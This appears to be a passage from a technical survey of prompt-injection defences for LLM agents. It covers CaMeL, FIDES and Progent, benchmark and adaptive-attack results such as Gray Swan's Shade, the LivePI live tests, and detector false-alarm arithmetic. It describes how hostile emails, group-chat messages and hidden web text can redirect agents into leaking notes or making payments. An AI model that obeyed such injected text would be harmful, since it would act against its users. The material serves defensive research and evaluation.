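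### CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

Three other designs check the agent's tool calls in general, and none of them has to recognise an attack first.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as one that fetches emails, summarises them and displays the result. The second reads the emails but cannot call tools or change the program, so a stranger's email cannot add a step that sends out the user's notes. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the tracking and policy checks also stop attacks that keep the same steps but change a value, such as a recipient's address.

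Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced FIDES, which attaches labels to data. One label records whether the data is trusted and another records who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, the label of z combines theirs:

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. When data from two sources is combined, only people allowed to read both sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read the meeting notes and Ben, Carl and Dee may read the budget, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carl. Before a tool call, ordinary code can check that the decision came from a trusted context, that every recipient may read the data, or both. If a stranger tries to get the agent to send him the notes, the second check stops the message because he may not read them, even if he has completely fooled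 the model.

An ordinary agent would lose its trusted status as soon as it read an email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without seeing the contents. For example, a user might want a calendar entry if any of her last three emails requests a meeting. A separate model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the meeting details, which go directly to the calendar tool. A hostile email could still create a false appointment, but it could not make the planning model do something else.

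In AgentDojo tests on the older GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended agent and none on FIDES with its policies enforced. The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
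| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons before acting, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules for the current task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The first rule allows the agent only to find that email. When the list turns out to include posting a summary to Slack, a language model proposes new rules. A separate program then checks mathematically whether they narrow or widen the agent's permissions. Narrower rules take effect at once, but wider ones need approval.

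Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, even though the researchers automatically approved every rule change to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of rule changes in AgentDojo needed approval.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare these designs and describe what they leave uncovered:

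- **Harm done by text alone.** A false claim, such as the supplier's about the disputed invoice, can still corrupt a summary.
- **Wrong labels.** If the user pastes a stranger's text into her own request, the system treats it as hers.
- **Indirect leaks.** CaMeL's developers showed two ways in which information could escape from their own design without an openly forbidden transfer.
- **Tasks that depend on outside text.** If the user wants the agent to act on what an email says, the email has to influence the action.

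### What the checks cost

Many ordinary tasks require an agent to choose its steps from what it reads. Costa and colleagues found that this was true of about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5% of its office tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most could not support such tasks.

These defenses also differ in how much computation they use. According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. When they tested Progent on a small open model, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The team sells security tools built on this kind of design, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

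Vague requests weaken any check that infers permissions from the user's words. When a task said only "complete the form", SUPERVISOR sometimes allowed fields for private information that the task did not need. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier reviewing its coding agent's actions may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous, and that it sometimes blocks harmless ones.

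A system can ask the user in unclear cases, but users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. In a controlled study, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each, presented as a routine prompt. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check caught 89%. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught it about 5% of the time, so confirmations are most useful when they are rare.

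Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that this changes how developers should weigh the drawbacks of a defence. Benchmarks let an undefended agent act freely, but real products ask for approval before consequential actions. An agent with labels needs to ask only when it cannot show that an action follows the policy. On AgentDojo, even basic labelling cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion.

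The agent PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of outside text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email also contains an eleventh, hostile task, that approval covers it too.

### What a pattern library still adds

A pattern library is useful at that point. If the harness scans the email before the user endorses it, a match on a known attack gives her a specific reason to look closely. A match can also make later checks stricter, as in the defence Zhao and colleagues built for OpenClaw. Ordinary mail then goes through with fewer interruptions.

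The pattern library can also catch some attacks that never lead to a forbidden action. For example, if a web page contains familiar attack wording meant to make an agent recommend a product, a rule can flag the page even though the agent only writes a reply.

After an attack, the log of an action check shows only that the assistant tried to send the notes to an outside address. With a rule that matches the attack, the company can search other inboxes for the same pattern, including inboxes where it failed. Google has also used known attacks to train Gemini.

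The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two approaches, since fixed limits alone may not balance security and usefulness well. If the budget covers only one, it should go to the limits when the agent can send money or private files, because an attacker who escapes detection can then take only the actions that the task allows.

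## What tests of detectors show and miss

Developers choosing between defences depend on published test results. These results vary with who is attacking, how many attempts they get and which protections are running, so the same agent can look almost immune to attack in one test and vulnerable in another.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Early agent benchmarks came with a small set of handwritten injections. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most published attack success rates still come from fixed sets like these.

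Testing detectors on a fixed set of texts takes few resources, anyone can repeat the test, and every detector faces the same texts. But real attackers can write attacks that aren't in the set, and developers may have trained their models on a public set. Zhao and colleagues explain that the Agent Red Teaming benchmark keeps most of its attacks private to limit such training, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the attacks.

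Fixed test sets also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting results with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the success rate against the same model was 4.8%. The rate for Claude Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Anthropic had also changed which of its general safety filters were running, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

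An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the target, but researchers use "adaptive" in two ways. In their PIPETTE study, He and colleagues call an attacker who revises the text after seeing how the agent responds iterative-adaptive, and one who knows how the defence works and plans around it defence-adaptive. The stranger who wants the meeting notes would be iterative-adaptive if he reworded his email after each failure, and defence-adaptive if he read the detector's rules before writing it. Participants in LLMail-Inject did both. A report that describes attacks only as "adaptive" therefore leaves out an important detail, which is whether the attacker saw the agent's responses, knew the defence, or both.

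Adaptive attacks have defeated twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes a month-long public contest in which people made more than two million attempts to get 50 agents, built on models from ten laboratories, to break their rules. Only about one chat in 25 succeeded, but every agent failed at least once. Zou added that some newer models were improving quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the company's latest models scored too well on the common robustness tests for those tests to measure further progress.

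### One model under two tests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers both kinds of test. The fixed set is Gray Swan's benchmark, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models in public competitions.

The adaptive test uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan also built. Shade practised on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then ran it unchanged against newer models, with 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios.

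Many of Anthropic's products also have detectors, called probes, that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Gray Swan ran Shade both with and without these probes. In every row below, the models reasoned before acting.

| Test and measure | Attempts allowed | Probes | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, chance of at least one success | 1 | Off | 0.1% | 0.4% |
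| Benchmark, chance of at least one success | 10 | Off | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Benchmark, chance of at least one success | 15 | Off | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Shade, successful attempts | 200 per scenario | Off | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Shade, successful attempts | 200 per scenario | On | 2.05% | 0.39% |
| Shade, scenarios broken at least once | 200 per scenario | Off | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Shade, scenarios broken at least once | 200 per scenario | On | 18 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

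Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the benchmark but worse against Shade. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than either against Shade, which succeeded in only 7 of 40 scenarios without the probes. Neither ranking is definitive. Shade learned its methods on earlier Claude models, and those methods may transfer better to some successors than to others. The benchmark ranking is based on very few successful attacks, since Anthropic's counts for Fable 5.1 add up to five in 7,124 runs.

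The probes cut Fable 5.1's successful attempts by 78%, but the number of scenarios that Shade could break fell by only 42%. The second figure matters more to an attacker who needs to steal a file only once. Some scenarios must be much easier to break than others. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success, Shade would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, but it failed to break nine. The average doesn't show developers which scenarios are easier to break.

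Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and 200 failed emails would probably attract attention. The test therefore doesn't predict how often customers will suffer an attack, but it reveals weaknesses that 15 attempts with older texts can miss.

An earlier Claude model's attack success rate varied so much with the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards that a rate quoted without those conditions is hard to interpret. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

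Prompt injection attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The Decoder concluded that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but with so few scenarios, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Anthropic's later system card also describes browser attacks first developed against Opus 4.7 that still succeed against more recent models when the additional safeguards are off.

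Anthropic has since released two newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that it became worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in themselves. A benchmark that puts every attack in a tool result would miss this weakness. The table covers Fable 5.1, whose successor was announced on November 9 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

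### Comparing companies

OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on October 7. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection.

GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% would convert to an attack success rate of 2.87%, but comparing that with Fable 5.1's 1.0% would mean little unless the attacks, attempts and safeguards matched. If 2.87% is the rate for a single attempt, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time. If it already allows for many attempts, GPT-6 Sol is much more robust than that.

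Other companies' tests offer some evidence about Google's models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate of any model from outside Anthropic, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic notes that Gray Swan probably tested these models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, while the Claude models ran without their injection probes. Anthropic also left out models that competition entrants had targeted, because attacks designed for a particular model tend to work better on it.

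*FrontierBreach* tests the newer Gemini 4 Carbon on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modelled on real incidents. The benchmark comes from PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the detection method described earlier. PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on this model. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if its claim is right, a score of zero on other benchmarks reflects the limits of those tests as well as the strength of the model.

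A comparison between models can be unfair even when they all face the same attacker. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent sessions, inserted an injection written by Shade, and continued each session with a different model. The report advises caution in comparing models because Shade trained against Claude. A model can also behave unexpectedly when it takes over a session that another model began.

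One remedy is to change a single condition at a time. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents an adaptive, "isolated-variable" method based on a study of 14 models. This kind of method can separate the effect of a model from that of its settings, if the settings are what the tester thinks they are. Gray Swan found that some earlier Claude runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default had changed. Anthropic's September figures correct the error.

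### What a live setting changed

Zhao and colleagues built LivePI partly because a simulated mailbox can record that an agent tried to send an email, but may not capture whether the account had the right contacts, attachments and permissions, or whether the message arrived. LivePI therefore gave OpenClaw working test accounts. An attack counted only if the attacker's text influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. A language model judged each session, and where the goal had a concrete effect, the researchers also checked evidence such as sent mail and transaction records.

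The overall success rates of 10.7% to 29.6% all come from the live setting, so they do not measure how much realism raised or lowered the result. The results by channel are more informative. Fifteen of the 169 attacks arrived through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack groups, and all 15 worked on every model. The most resistant model's overall rate works out to 18 successful attacks, so only three of the other 154 worked, or about 2%. Without the group chat attacks, the measured success rate against that model would have been less than a fifth as high. On the least resistant model, 35 of the other 154 attacks worked, or 23%, so its weakness was much more general.

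In the chat attacks, an unverified member of the group mentioned the agent and asked for something. A harness may pass such a message to the model in a role that carries instructions, as if the user had written it. A test would miss this fault if its simulator labeled the message as outside data.

The agents' other recurring failure, less specific to live accounts, was following hostile steps mixed in with legitimate ones during longer tasks. Attacks through code repositories also often worked, but LivePI has only four of them, too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

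### How common attacks are

The scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite found about one injection per 100,000 pages. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections over three months, which is fast growth but from a low level. If one page in 100,000 contains a malicious injection, a 32% increase adds about one such page in every 300,000.

Pages containing injections are rare and hard to count because the scan itself relies on a detector, which can make mistakes. In a scan of 1.2 billion pages, a false positive rate of 0.001% would produce 12,000 false hits, as many as the total reported. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how carefully the researchers confirmed the hits and how many injections the scan missed. Many injections also fail. In two public competitions, only about 2% of the distinct texts submitted achieved the intended objective.

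Other reports confirm that criminals have begun to try indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for such attacks.

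Some attackers target the detector itself. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes malicious programs, found in March, that contained messages meant to mislead the AI system checking them. Cloudflare's researchers added different amounts of such text to programs already known to be malicious or abusive, and measured how language models classified them. This design is useful for testing any detector that relies on a language model, because the correct answer is known and the harmful code stays the same, so a change in the verdict points to the added text.

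An average over the whole web is also a poor guide to the risk for a particular agent. Attackers can put their text where agents are likely to read it, and anyone can write to a public email address. An agent that shops online or reads a company's support inbox may encounter attacks at a much higher rate than one in 100,000.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a company's agents read ten million web pages, of which 100, or one in 100,000, are hostile. A detector with 61% recall catches 61 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.2%, it also flags about 20,000 harmless pages, so only about one alert in 330 is real.

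These rates are illustrative because they come from different datasets. The recall and false positive rate are close to figures ATR has reported, but no single test measured both rates and the share of hostile pages. The combination may overstate how well a detector performs, since ATR's stricter setting also catches fewer attacks.

The general formula is

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of pages that are hostile, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Changing only p gives these results for the same detector:

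| Hostile pages | Attacks in ten million pages | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 61 | 20,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 6,100 | 19,980 | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 610,000 | 18,000 | 97% |

In many test sets, the share of attacks is similar to the bottom row's or higher, while a web agent may face a share closer to the top row's.

Better recall would barely improve precision. A detector that caught all 100 attacks but still flagged 0.2% of harmless pages would have a precision of 0.5%. At 61% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about six in a million for half the alerts to be real.

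Few test sets are large enough to confirm such a rate. If a detector flags none of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject, its true false positive rate on similar text could be as high as 0.9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would produce nearly 90,000 false alarms on ten million pages. To confirm a rate of six in a million, a tester would need to run the detector on about half a million harmless pages without a false alarm. Those pages would also have to resemble the ones the agent will read, because a detector that rarely flags news articles can often flag security blogs that quote attacks.

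Whether 20,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If staff spend a minute on each alert, they need more than eight working weeks to find 61 attacks. If the agent skips a flagged page and reads another, it loses one harmless page in 500, which most users would never notice. But an agent processing invoices can't skip a genuine invoice so easily.

A slower second detector can check the alerts. If it dismissed 99% of the false ones and kept every real one, 200 false alerts would remain alongside the 61 real ones. This estimate may be too optimistic, because a harmless page that triggers one detector may also trigger the other. Developers should test the two detectors together rather than multiply their separate error rates.

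### What a detector's report should state

A buyer needs more than one recall figure to judge whether a detector suits her agent. A detector's test report should give recall separately for each class of attack, with the number of texts in each, since common benchmarks leave out whole classes. It should list the channels the attacks arrived through, including text the user pasted in. It should also give the date of the attack set and disclose whether the developers used any of it to train the detector or write its rules.

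A report should describe the harmless test texts in as much detail as the attacks, including where they came from, how many there were and how many the detector flagged. Ordinary emails and web pages show how the detector will behave most of the time. Harmless texts that resemble attacks, such as a request to ignore a typo, test for over-defence and need a separate result. The report should also give the share of attacks in the test alongside any precision figure.

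A report on an adaptive trial should state what the attackers knew about the defence, what feedback they received after each attempt and how many attempts they had. *AutoPI* gives the success rate for different numbers of attempts, which is more useful than a single figure because readers can find the rate that fits their own situation. The report should also list every safeguard that was running. It should give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, as Anthropic does for Shade.

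Finally, the report should include the time and computing the detector adds to each text or action, the ordinary tasks it interrupts or spoils, and the hours people spend on its alerts. The buyer can then put her own volume of text and estimate of how common attacks are into the precision formula to work out how many alerts her staff would have to read each day.
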